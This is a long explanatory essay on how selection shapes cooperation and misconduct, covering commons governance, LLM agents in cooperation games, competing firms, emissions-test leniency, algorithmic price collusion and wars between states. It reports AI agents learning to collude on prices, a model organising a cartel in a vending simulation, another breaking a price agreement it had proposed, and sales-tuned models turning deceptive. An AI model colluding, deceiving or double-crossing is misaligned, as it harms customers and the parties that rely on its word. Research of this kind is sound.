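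A smaller penalty slows the spread of polluters without stopping it. With an expected penalty of $200, their share grows from 1% to 1.14% in the first round, compared with 1.43% without a rule. With an expected penalty of $400, their share falls from 50% to 33% after one round and 18% after four.

Two penalties with the same average cost can have different effects on copying. A 5% chance of a $7,000 fine and a 50% chance of a $700 fine both cost a polluter $350 a month on average. But 54% of polluters avoid the rare fine for a whole year, compared with only about one in 4,000 for the frequent fine. Those who avoid the rare fine finish the year $3,600 ahead of a farm with a filter, and neighbours who imitate the richest farms will imitate them, as with the careless labs in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation. A farm that earns less than $1,000 a month may also be unable to pay $7,000, which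 would make the rare fine even less of a deterrent.

Somebody has to pay the inspectors too. If inspection costs each farm $10 a month, a farm that runs its filter but refuses to pay for inspection earns $10 more than its neighbours. Game theorists call this second-order free riding. It can leave nobody to enforce the rule, which brings back the original problem.

People often pay for enforcement. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) reviews experiments in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared fund. Fehr and Gächter found in 2000 that cooperation lasts when players can punish one another, and Gürerk and colleagues found in 2006 that players choose to join groups that have sanctions. A rule can therefore spread through competition if people can compare groups and are free to leave.

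### Rules that users make for themselves

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom gathered evidence from real pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule dating from 1517 barred people from sending more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. Neighbours could easily count cows, and the official who fined offenders kept half of each fine. In Alanya, Turkey, fishers drew lots for named fishing spots and then moved along by one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. Monitoring took almost no extra effort, because anyone who took someone else's spot was likely to meet the fisher whose turn it was, who had a reason to defend it.

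The lasting arrangements that Ostrom studied tended to have clear limits on who could use the resource, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that began small and rose for repeat offenders. The users could change the rules, and governments at least tolerated their right to make rules. These cases refute the idea that shared resources always end in ruin without private ownership or outside control. They can't show how often users succeed, because Ostrom chose many of them for having lasted.

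She also studied failures, such as Bodrum, another Turkish fishery, where trawlers and other newcomers arrived and no local body could limit their numbers. The lake would be just as vulnerable to newcomers. If 700 new farms opened outside the agreement and polluted, every farm with a filter would earn nothing, even if all the original thousand kept their promises.

In the Sri Lankan fishing village of Mawelle, villagers took turns fishing from the beach, but the number of nets kept growing because people with political influence blocked enforcement of the limit. Rule-makers are vulnerable to this kind of influence because breaking a rule often benefits a few people a lot and harms many others a little. Someone who owned 100 of the farms on the lake would gain $20,000 a month if an inspector let her switch off all her filters. Each of the other 900 farms would lose only $100 a month, which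 is hardly enough to justify campaigning against her.

Some competitors have no authority above them. Countries that share a sea can sign a treaty and inspect one another's fleets, but a country that breaks the treaty may refuse to pay any fine. The others must then rely on reciprocity, which is difficult in large groups.

### Evolving populations of language models

Researchers have begun to test these mechanisms on populations of AI agents. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, an early experiment with models that are now old, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had twelve copies of one language model play a donor game. Each agent began with 10 units. Over 12 rounds, donors chose how much to give a partner, who received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, but donors saw what the recipient had last given and how that recipient's partner had behaved, so reputations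 could matter. The richer half survived each generation, and six new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' advice.

Over ten generations, average wealth rose in populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell with GPT-4o. Claude's success depended on how much the first generation donated. Cooperation grew in the three runs where first-generation donations averaged 50% to 54% of the donor's resources, but not in the two that started at 44% and 47%. When agents could also give up some of their own wealth to destroy twice that amount of a partner's, Claude's populations grew richer and punished in only 0.06% of encounters, while Gemini's punished in 14% and grew poorer. Selection may not explain all of these results, since new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from.

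In a later line of work, models write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma after being told to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) introduced the method, and *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) applied it to four newer models. Twelve agents competed, and successful attitudes replaced others until only one was left. Claude Sonnet 4.6's cooperative strategies averaged 2.98 points a round against one another, while its aggressive strategies averaged 1.00 among themselves. When the attitudes started in equal numbers, the aggressive one took over in 2% of 500 runs for three of the models and 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

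That advantage was fragile. When eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive and a tenth of all moves were flipped at random, aggression won between 52% and 77% of runs, depending on the model and the prompt, compared with the 67% expected if attitudes made no difference. Asking Claude to criticise and rewrite its strategies also raised aggression's share of wins from 2% to 23% in the equal, error-free contest, because the aggressive strategies became more effective.

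*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that rules change what wins. It had six models play four games similar to the prisoner's dilemma, with and without rules designed to support cooperation. It then applied 1,000 steps of the replicator equation to the models' shares of the population. On its scale, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

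| Rule | Average payoff with equal shares | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| A mediator that can act for the players | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts with payments between players | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without any rule, selection drove out GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated often. With any of the three rules in the table, the same selection process raised payoffs almost to the maximum without relying on goodwill, since every model was instructed to maximise its own points. The result depended on mediators and contracts always working as promised, so it does not account for weak monitoring or capture. Reputation was much less effective, with an average payoff of only 0.23 to 0.32 when players changed partners each round and could see one another's records.

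Cooperation is harder in large groups, as it was on the lake. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who each chose one of three models and told it to be either selfish or public-spirited. Across 2,000 generations, users tended to copy others who earned more. The games had no sanctions or individual reputations.

| Game | Welfare in groups of 4 | Welfare in groups of 64 |
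|---|---|---|
| Paying into a shared fund | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% |

On this scale, 0% is the worst possible total payoff and 100% is the best. Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection helped in the small groups, some of which happened to contain only public-spirited agents. In the shared-fund game, players also lose less by contributing in a small group, since a player who pays in one unit gets back half of it in a group of four but only 3% in a group of 64.

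A large population can nevertheless help if the groups inside it stay small. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in groups of six that had to raise 120 units over ten rounds or risk losing their savings. When the whole population was a single group, imitation favoured Qwen3-235B, which often stopped contributing in the last round. With a 90% risk of disaster, groups selected this way reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for groups of models picked at random. When 30 agents mixed at random in groups of six, imitation at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which nearly always contributed its fair share. A population of seven or eight agents was enough to produce this change. As with the extortioners, lowering a rival's payoff matters less when there are competitors outside the match.

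Four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk, so the fair payers were not responding to the danger, and selection was acting on fixed habits. Huynh and colleagues also cite an experiment by Celiktemel and colleagues in which prompts evolved towards defection under selection among individuals but stayed cooperative under selection among groups.

Selection can act on agents that don't know the rule. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran populations of 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents for 25 rounds of arithmetic. Agents received 100 units for each answer, and new agents with altered copies of the most profitable agents' instructions replaced any that went bankrupt. No agent knew how it earned money or whether its answers were right. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right at least 80% of the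 time to break even, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In a second market, wrong answers carried no penalty, but agents paid for each token, or fragment of text, that they wrote. Average length fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell to 10%, although the payment rule didn't reward wrong answers. The charge on length also selected against accuracy because agents that wrote less did less working.

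## Competition between firms

The arithmetic agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market did not know how they earned money, but when the market charged them for errors, it still filled with accurate agents. Economists have long made a similar argument about firms. Managers may set prices by habit or guesswork, but if the firms that happen to come close to the most profitable price grow while the others shrink, an economist can predict the market as if every manager had calculated that price.

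### The "as if" argument and its critics

Milton Friedman used this argument in 1953 to defend the standard assumption that firms maximise profit. He compared a firm to an expert billiards player, who plays as if he knew the mathematics of colliding balls.

Alchian had made a weaker claim three years earlier. He argued that a firm only has to beat its actual rivals, so its method may be far from the best possible. Trial and error does not reliably lead the firm to the best method. Alchian compared a firm that improves in small steps to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. The grasshopper can climb to the top of one rock, but it might have to go down again to reach the top of the mound.

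The economist Sidney Winter raised further objections from 1964 onwards. A habit that leads a firm to the most profitable choice today may ruin it when conditions change. Selection can favour a way of making decisions only if firms stick to it and the profitable ones choose to expand. New firms with poor methods may also keep arriving as fast as old ones fail. But Winter and Richard Nelson built a model in which the argument works, as Blume and Easley explain in their survey. In this model, prices never change and every firm has the same technology, so one decision rule is always the most profitable, and firms that use it outgrow the rest.

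In real markets, prices respond to what firms produce, so the competition is frequency-dependent, like the competition on the lake. Blume and Easley (2002) worked out the consequences in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*. In their main model, owners can pay for production only out of their own firm's past revenue, and each owner decides how much of it to reinvest and how much to spend on themselves.

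Survival in this model depends on both the firm's rate of return and the owner's patience. Suppose one fish farmer earns a 10% return and reinvests 90% of her revenue each year, while another earns 5% and reinvests 96%. The first farmer's capital shrinks by 1% a year, because 1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99. The second farmer's grows by 0.8%, because 1.05 × 0.96 = 1.008, so the less profitable farm takes over. Among equally patient owners, a firm that maximises profit drives out any firm whose returns are consistently lower, as Friedman predicted.

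Even then, the market as a whole may perform badly. Suppose some farms can raise only trout and others only carp, all of them reinvest everything they earn, and customers like the two fish equally. When one fish is twice as plentiful as the other, it sells for a quarter of the other's price. If trout farms start with two-thirds of the money, they produce twice as much fish as the carp farms but take in only half as much revenue. The next season the carp farms have two-thirds of the money and produce twice as much fish as the trout farms, so the positions reverse again, and this cycle repeats forever. No farm could earn more from the kind of fish it can raise, but customers always get too much of one fish and too little of the other.

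Blume and Easley proved that such a market reaches an efficient result if it settles down, but it may never do so. When prices are sensitive enough to output, the market can move in cycles or chaotically. In one of their examples, the economy could produce more of some goods without producing less of any others.

Outside investors won't necessarily solve the problem by moving money to the right firms. If all investors predict returns correctly, they never fund a badly run firm, so there are none for selection to eliminate. If some are mistaken, their money can keep badly run firms open. Blume and Easley give examples in which the mistaken investors grow richer, much as Ben overtook the better-informed Ann in the betting market by saving more.

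Bad luck can also bankrupt firms that serve their owners well. Dutta and Radner, in a 1999 paper described in the survey, studied firms that maximise their expected dividends. Such a firm pays its owners any cash above a certain level, which limits its reserves, so a long enough run of losses will eventually bankrupt it. A firm that hoards cash serves its owners less well but is more likely to survive.

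In 1957 the economist Tjalling Koopmans concluded from the dispute that if selection is the reason for believing that firms maximise profit, economists should "postulate that basis itself" and see what it implies. Selection may lead to profit-maximising firms in an inefficient market, or it may favour firms that do not maximise profit.

### Productive plants and profitable ones

Data on factories can show which qualities help a business survive, but researchers usually know only a factory's sales revenue, which depends on both how much it makes and how much it charges. Suppose two bakeries use the same flour, labour and ovens. One bakes 110 loaves and sells them at $1.80 each, for $198. The other bakes 100 and sells them at $2.20 each, for $220. The second bakery looks more productive when measured by revenue, although it makes less bread.

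In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) separated the effects of efficiency and demand by studying US plants that made simple products, such as bread, concrete and ice, for which they had both quantities and prices. Plants that produced more from the same inputs tended to charge less, while plants that earned more revenue from the same inputs tended to charge more. Both efficiency and strong demand helped a plant survive, but demand mattered more. Earlier research had not separated the two, so it understated the effect of each. It also underestimated the productivity of new plants, because they charged lower prices than established ones.

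Markets select for profitability, and efficiency is only one source of it. A plant may also face strong demand because its product is better, because it has loyal customers, or because its nearest rival is fifty miles away. Customers benefit when selection favors plants with better products, but they may gain nothing when it favors plants with distant rivals.

### When customers want the wrong result

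Misconduct can also be profitable when customers want it. New York State requires regular emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to do them. The state sets the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete by charging less. Most drivers want their cars to pass, regardless of emissions. A garage that passes cars that should fail may keep their owners' repair business for years, while other people breathe the pollution.

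*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Each extra rival within 0.2 miles was associated with a rise of about 0.09 percentage points in a garage's pass rate, after adjusting for each car's make, model, age and mileage. Since 7% of cars failed, that rise is equivalent to roughly one in 80 failing cars passing instead.

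Several comparisons count against the idea that garages in busy areas see better cars or learn from nearby mechanics how to fix them. Some garages test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police force, and their pass rates did not rise when other garages were close by. The effect was also confined to cars built before 2001, which garages could pass more easily under the rules by wiping the fault codes from the car's computer. Owners of luxury cars, who are less likely to shop around, got no extra leniency.

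Forty per cent of new garages closed within a year. Pass rates at new garages rose about four times as much with each nearby rival as those at established garages. With no rivals nearby, new garages were stricter than established ones.

Bennett and colleagues did not test whether strict garages were more likely to close, so managers' incentives alone may explain the leniency, without any selection. But garages did lose business by being strict. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return the following year, and selection requires this kind of difference.

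The effect of one more rival in New York is small, perhaps because most garages there already had many rivals. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) studies Chile, where the government decides how many firms may test cars in each town. About half of the markets had only one firm. Between 2015 and 2024, the government let additional firms into 13 markets. The paper compares results for the same car at the same station before and after the new firms entered, using more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old.

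When a competitor arrived, the pass rate for smog checks at existing stations rose by about 5 percentage points from 90%, roughly halving the failures. The rise began about six months before the new station opened, perhaps because existing stations were already building a reputation for easy passes. Most of the increase came when a market went from one firm to two. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many stations, they detected no effect. So a small response to an additional competitor doesn't rule out a large response to the first.

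The air probably got worse as well. Fine-particle pollution rose by about 20% in markets that gained a firm, although this estimate is imprecise and the increase fades after two years. The estimates for pass rates are smaller and noisier unless each station is allowed its own long-term trend. The rate of traffic accidents did not change.

Barahona and colleagues recommend that firms bid for the right to be a town's only vehicle tester, so that a driver whose car failed could not take it to a more lenient station nearby. They estimate that vehicle emissions are 31% higher in Santiago and 19% higher in the rest of Chile than they would be under this rule. Drivers would lose little in service, because competition had not made stations cleaner or easier to use. It had shortened inspections by 26%, but some of the time saved may have come from less careful testing.

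### Credit ratings

Rating agencies grade how likely companies are to repay their debts. The company that issues the debt usually pays for the rating and wants a high one, while investors want an accurate one. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, grew large enough to compete with them.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared industries and years in which Fitch's market share was larger or smaller. Where Fitch had a larger share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings. Their ratings also corresponded less closely to the interest rates that investors demanded, and were worse at predicting which companies would default. The worse predictions matter most, because higher ratings alone might have meant that companies had become safer.

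But Fitch did not enter industries at random. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the result and found no significant link between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after accounting for lasting differences between industries. If Fitch did well in industries whose companies already had good ratings, competition would have appeared to inflate ratings in the original comparison even if it had no effect. The evidence on ratings is therefore weaker than the evidence on smog checks, where Barahona and colleagues could follow the same car.

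### Hospitals under two sets of rules

In 2006 the English government began to let National Health Service patients choose their hospital. It paid hospitals a fixed price for each treatment, so they had to attract patients through quality. In *Death by Market Power* (2013), Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper compared changes in areas with many hospitals, where choice could make a difference, with those in areas with few. After the reform, patients in the more competitive areas were less likely to die and went home sooner, and their treatment cost no more. The 2010 working paper estimated that each 10% fall in market concentration reduced deaths within 30 days of a heart attack by about 3%.

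Areas with many hospitals are mostly cities, so the comparison assumes that death rates in cities and elsewhere would have followed similar trends without the reform. Heart-attack patients rarely choose where an ambulance takes them. The researchers used these patients' death rate as a sign of how well a hospital was run overall, which critics of this kind of research have questioned.

An earlier English experiment had the opposite result. In the 1990s, hospitals negotiated prices with the public bodies that bought care for patients, and nobody routinely published death rates. Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage reported in 2008 that competition shortened waiting times but raised the death rate from heart attacks. Buyers could easily compare prices and waiting lists, and hospitals seem to have improved those by neglecting care that buyers could not see.

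### Competition and morals in the laboratory

Markets differ in many ways at once, so other researchers have run controlled experiments. A typical experiment tests whether participants lie more, or give less to charity, when they compete for a prize. Individual experiments had given conflicting results, so Christoph Huber and colleagues invited research teams to submit designs for *Competition and Moral Behavior* (2023). They drew 45 designs at random from the 95 they received and divided 18,123 online participants among the chosen designs.

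Competition made behaviour slightly worse overall, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. If one competing and one non-competing person were picked at random, the competing person would behave worse about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition made no difference. Results varied across the designs by much more than chance would explain, so any single design could have been misleading.

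The experiments measure how people react to competition in a short session. They leave out selection, because no participant went out of business for being honest or grew by cheating. Competition could therefore have a small average effect on individuals but a large effect on an industry, if the few who respond most strongly take over the market.

### What separates the cases

Smog checks and the later hospital reform both had fixed prices, so competitors had to offer something other than a lower bill. This competition produced false certificates in smog checks and seems to have saved lives in hospitals.

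| Case | Who chooses, and what they want | What sellers compete on | Who bears the harm of poor work | Effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smog checks in New York and Chile | Drivers, who want a pass | Leniency | Everyone who breathes the air | Worse |
| Credit ratings | Companies, which want a high grade | Leniency and fees | Investors | Worse, but disputed |
| English hospitals in the 1990s | Public buyers, who want low prices and short waits | Price and waiting times | Patients | Shorter waits, more deaths |
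| English hospitals after 2006 | Patients, who want good care | Quality | Patients | Fewer deaths |

The best explanation for the difference is whether the person who chooses the seller also suffers from poor work and can detect it. A patient who picks a bad hospital may die there, but a driver with a false certificate breathes only a tiny part of the extra pollution, like Steve with his waste. Fixing the price makes sellers compete on quality, but "quality" then means whatever the chooser values.

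Buyers can't reject a fault that harms them if they can't see it. Sales pitches have this problem. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* quotes an experiment in which language models optimised to sell more also became more deceptive. The explanation also rests on four cases, which is not many for a general rule. It does predict that competition among smog testers would do less harm if the government chose the station instead of the driver. Barahona and colleagues suggest a version of this, in which each driver is assigned a station and pays a tax to switch.

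### Pricing programs that learn not to compete

Competition can also fail because firms stop competing, and customers then pay more. A thousand fish farms could hardly keep prices high together, but two firms that meet every day can do so more easily because each can punish the other's price cuts. Software that sets prices may learn to keep them high in this way without being instructed to.

Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues tested the idea in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Two simulated firms sold similar products, and each left its prices to a program that knew nothing about the market. The programs used Q-learning, a simple method of trial and error. Each one kept a score for every price it could charge in every situation, where a situation consisted of both firms' latest prices. With 15 possible prices, that made 225 situations and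 3,375 scores. After each round, the program updated one score:

new score = (1 − *α*) × old score + *α* × (profit this round + *δ* × best score in the new situation)

Here *α* is how quickly the program learns and *δ* is how much it values future profit. At first the programs mostly picked prices at random, but over time they more often chose the price with the highest score.

In the main version, each unit cost $1 to make. Ordinary competition would have led to a price of about $1.47, and a monopolist who owned both firms would have charged about $1.92. The programs usually settled on prices between these two, and earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. With four firms, they still earned more than half of that extra profit.

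To check whether prices were high only because the programs had learned badly, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in the next round, which made the first cut unprofitable, and both then raised their prices back to the old level within several rounds. Nobody had told the programs to punish each other, and they could communicate only through prices.

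The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues did not know which stations had bought it, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as a station starting to change its prices far more often. Stations without local rivals did not earn higher margins after they appeared to adopt the software, which suggests that it did not simply make them better at judging demand. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted it. The 2020 working paper estimated that rise at 28%, and it took about a year to appear, as one would expect if the programs had to learn.

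A station gained nothing by adopting the software alone, so competition between the two stations in a town did not spread it. It could still spread between towns if owners noticed that pairs of stations with the software earned more than pairs without it. In the two-pond example, filters similarly became more common because the pond with more of them did better.

### Whether the collusion would survive outside a simulation

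Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 rounds on average to settle. That would take more than 2,300 years if a firm changed its prices once a day, and eight years if it changed them every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that a firm could train its program in a simulation before using it.

In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn took pricing programs that had learned to collude with one partner and paired them with new partners. The collusion consistently broke down, and prices returned to the competitive level. The programs had learned how to deal with one rival, much like the Core War specialists that could beat few opponents other than the one they had trained against. When the researchers limited the programs to simpler strategies, which fitted the old partner less closely, the programs continued to collude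 with new partners.

The way a program learns also affects the prices it sets. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found in 2022 that prices fell close to the competitive level if a program also calculated what it would have earned from prices it had not charged. Firms that want their software to learn quickly have a good reason to add this feature, because it lets the program learn from every price at once. Competition to have the best software might therefore lead firms to undo the collusion unintentionally.

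Language models don't need the long training, because they start with some knowledge of business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4, now an old model, set prices in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. Pairs of agents soon charged well above the competitive price, although their instructions did not mention collusion. Small changes in wording had large effects. Prices were higher when the instructions stressed long-run profit than when they pointed out that a lower price would sell more. The agents' written plans often mentioned a wish to avoid price wars.

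### Rival vending machines

More recent models have run entire simulated businesses. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by Andon Labs in which an agent operates a vending machine for a simulated year, negotiates with suppliers, and sets prices. In Arena mode, several agents run machines at the same location. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had organised a price-fixing cartel in this mode.

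A round in July 2026 showed how fragile such a cartel can be. The competitors were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 (Vending Times, *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, 2026). They could email one another under human pseudonyms, and knew their rivals were AI agents but not which models. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and the others agreed. Sol then immediately cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026).

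Suppose that 30 customers a day buy from the cheapest machine and divide equally when prices match. At $2.15, each machine sells ten bottles and makes a profit of $6.50. If Sol alone charges $2.14, it sells all 30 and makes $19.20, which explains the temptation to undercut. The promise also kept the prices of Sol's rivals high, so the agreement helped it take their customers.

TechFeed gives the final balances as about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. It says Opus 5's final balance averaged $11,182 across five separate one-year runs without competitors, a figure Vending Times instead reports as a winning balance. The gap between $11,182 and $7,000 shows roughly how much less a seller earns when it has rivals, even when the sellers try to fix prices.

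One round can't show that double-crossing usually wins. The ranking depended only on each agent's final bank balance, so a bad reputation couldn't hurt an agent afterwards. If Sol had played many rounds with partners who could recognise it, they might all have refused to make deals with it. Customers would benefit from that mistrust, since cartels charge less when their members cheat.

### What the law can reach

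In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, but it does not forbid charging a high price or matching a rival's. The emails between the vending agents would look like an agreement if people had sent them. Calvano and colleagues' programs exchanged only prices, so a court might find no agreement, although customers would lose just as much.

Governments have mainly acted against a different arrangement, in which competitors use the same company's software. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose program recommends rents to landlords and drew on private data from competing landlords. Under a settlement announced in November 2025, RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data is at least a year old. A California law in force since January 2026 bars firms from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade,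 and from pressuring others to follow the algorithm's recommendations. New York has banned landlords from using software to coordinate rents.

Firms can sometimes legally share pricing software. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled for Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same pricing program, because the guests who sued had not shown that the licences themselves restrained competition. None of these measures clearly covers two firms whose separate programs learn to keep prices high.

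The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law should prohibit certain kinds of pricing program, whether or not anyone had made an agreement. Regulators could feed a program invented prices and watch how it responded, much as Calvano and colleagues did when they forced a price cut. But a competitive firm also lowers its price when a rival does, because it would otherwise lose customers. Regulators would have to show that the program cut its price further than it needed to, to punish the rival for its own cut.

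## Competition between states and armies

Nobody can reliably punish a powerful state for starting a war the way a court can punish a firm for fixing prices. States that fight badly lose territory and sometimes their independence, so war seems to be a harsher form of selection than the market. The winning strategies in war harm the losers by design, and they can also harm the winner's own people or leave every country worse off than if none had armed.

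### Conquest, imitation and fear

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz compared states to firms in a market, without assuming that governments act rationally. *Reckless States and Realism* (Mearsheimer, 2009) explains that Waltz expected states to make frequent strategic mistakes and relied on selection to punish them.

Waltz also described socialisation, a process in which states copy one another and adopt the usual rules of the competition. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1871, other powers copied its general staff, and Japan, which had been training its army on French lines, switched to German advisers. The Bolsheviks scorned ordinary diplomacy when they came to power, but within a few years they were signing treaties as other states did. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Waltz expected states to grow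 more alike in their conduct than in their culture or type of government.

Governments that fear defeat may also adopt a strategy before any rival has won with it. This can spread the strategy faster than conquest or imitation, but governments have to guess what will win. Before 1914, many European generals expected rapid attacks to succeed, and their armies prepared for a war very different from the one they fought.

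The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that these pressures built the modern state. Rulers needed money to fight, so they created tax offices and bureaucracies. Those who raised the most money could field the largest armies. Tilly estimated that Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. He compared rulers to racketeers who sell protection against dangers they partly create. Their subjects paid taxes and died in wars, but some won courts and parliaments because rulers had to bargain with the people they taxed.

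Historians and political scientists still disagree about how much war explains the rise of large states in Europe. Scott Abramson (2017) mapped European states from 1100 to 1790 and found that small ones continued to thrive long after large armies should have wiped them out. He attributed this to the growth of towns and trade. Lars-Erik Cederman and colleagues (2023) compared borders with wars between 1490 and 1790 and found that war played a crucial part in the expansion of states. These findings could both be right if war enlarged some states while rich cities could afford to defend themselves.

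### Whether enough states die

Tilly's figures imply that the number of European states fell by about 0.75% a year on average, and some of those states disappeared through marriage or inheritance. Worldwide figures for later periods are similarly low. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal defines state death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state. In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), she reports that from 1816 to 1945, one state disappeared every three years on average, and about a quarter of all states died violently at some point. The world then had roughly 65 states, about a third of today's number, so a typical state had about a 1 in 200 chance of dying in any year. By comparison, 40% of new emissions-testing garages in New York closed within a year.

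At that rate, elimination changes the mix of strategies very slowly. Suppose half of the 65 states organise their armies badly, only those states are eliminated, and none of them reforms. Each then has about a 1% chance of being eliminated each year, and after 70 years a third of the surviving states still have badly organised armies. Most governments change their weapons and laws several times in that time.

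The states that die also aren't mainly the badly run ones. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, compared states that died with those that survived and found only a "tenuous" link between power and survival. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were much more likely to die, because each rival feared that the other would take the buffer first. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland in this way. A state can't copy another's location, so these states resemble Alchian's travellers, who ran out of petrol because they were on the wrong road. About half of the states that died violently since 1816 later came back, which weakens selection further.

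Lists of recognised states may leave out many of the losers, though. Douglas Lemke's data go back to 1810 and include groups that controlled territory but were never recognised as states. A review from PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, reports that conflict often strengthened these groups and that defeat made them more likely to cease to exist. Both findings fit Tilly's argument.

Waltz knew that few states are eliminated compared with firms. His theory can still hold because a rare defeat can lead many states that were never attacked to change their behaviour. They take the defeat as a warning, and most selection happens through imitation and preparation rather than elimination. Only France lost to Prussia in 1871, but every general staff in Europe studied the war.

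### What changed after 1945

Violent state death almost stopped after the Second World War. Fazal attributes much of this to a norm against conquest, which the United States helped to write into the United Nations Charter and then to enforce. She also lists other causes, including nuclear weapons, the shared memory of the war, and trade, which lets a country buy resources it would once have had to seize. All these causes arose at about the same time, so timing alone can't show how much the norm contributed. Fazal also found, as quoted in *what's the difference?* (2022), that states now disappear far more often through voluntary mergers and break-ups, such as those of Germany and Czechoslovakia, than through violence.

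Conquest of parts of states has declined less than conquest of whole states. Altman (2020), in *Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, found that attempts to seize part of another country remained far more common than earlier research had recognised. Attackers used to start a war and then occupy large areas. Now they more often seize a small area and hope to avoid a war. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a return to the older kind of conquest. Fazal (2025), in *Conquests Are Back*, describes the norm against conquest as crumbling.

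Weaker selection by war saved many states from conquest, but it also harmed some of their citizens. Safer borders gave governments slack, meaning that competition was weak enough for them to survive without using the most competitive strategy. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he didn't need a strong army to keep his neighbours out. Fazal also cites research linking the norm to longer civil wars, because governments that could no longer annex a weak neighbour sometimes kept a war going inside it instead.

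### Tests against historical data

In 2013 Peter Turchin, Thomas Currie and colleagues tested whether war could explain where large states arose. Their paper, *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, describes a simulation of Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE:

1. The map consists of squares 100 kilometres wide, and each farming square begins as an independent community.
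2. Communities sometimes gain institutions that hold large societies together, such as shared religions or bureaucracies. These are costly, so communities tend to lose them.
3. Military technology, such as chariots and cavalry, starts at the edge of the Eurasian steppe and spreads from square to square.
4. Communities attack their neighbours. Size and strong institutions help them win, while mountains help defenders.
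5. Winners annex the losers' squares, and the losers sometimes take on the winners' institutions. Better military technology makes this more likely.
6. Large states with weak institutions tend to break up.

Turchin and his co-authors compared their simulation's results with maps of real states larger than 100,000 square kilometres. The simulation accounted for 65% of the variation in where and when such states existed. When they removed the spread of military technology from the simulation, the figure fell to 16%.

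The drop shows that including something that spread from the steppe improves the fit, but not that it was cavalry, because trade or disease moving along the same routes might produce a similar map. In a letter to the journal, Russell Thomas disputed that horse-based warfare explained the pattern, and Turchin's team defended it as a plausible explanation.

A larger team led by Turchin compared rival explanations in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022). They used Seshat, a database of what historians and archaeologists know about past societies, century by century. They tested more than 100,000 combinations of 17 possible causes, including farming, class conflict, the provision of public goods and warfare. The best explanation combined productive farming with new military technology, above all iron weapons and cavalry.

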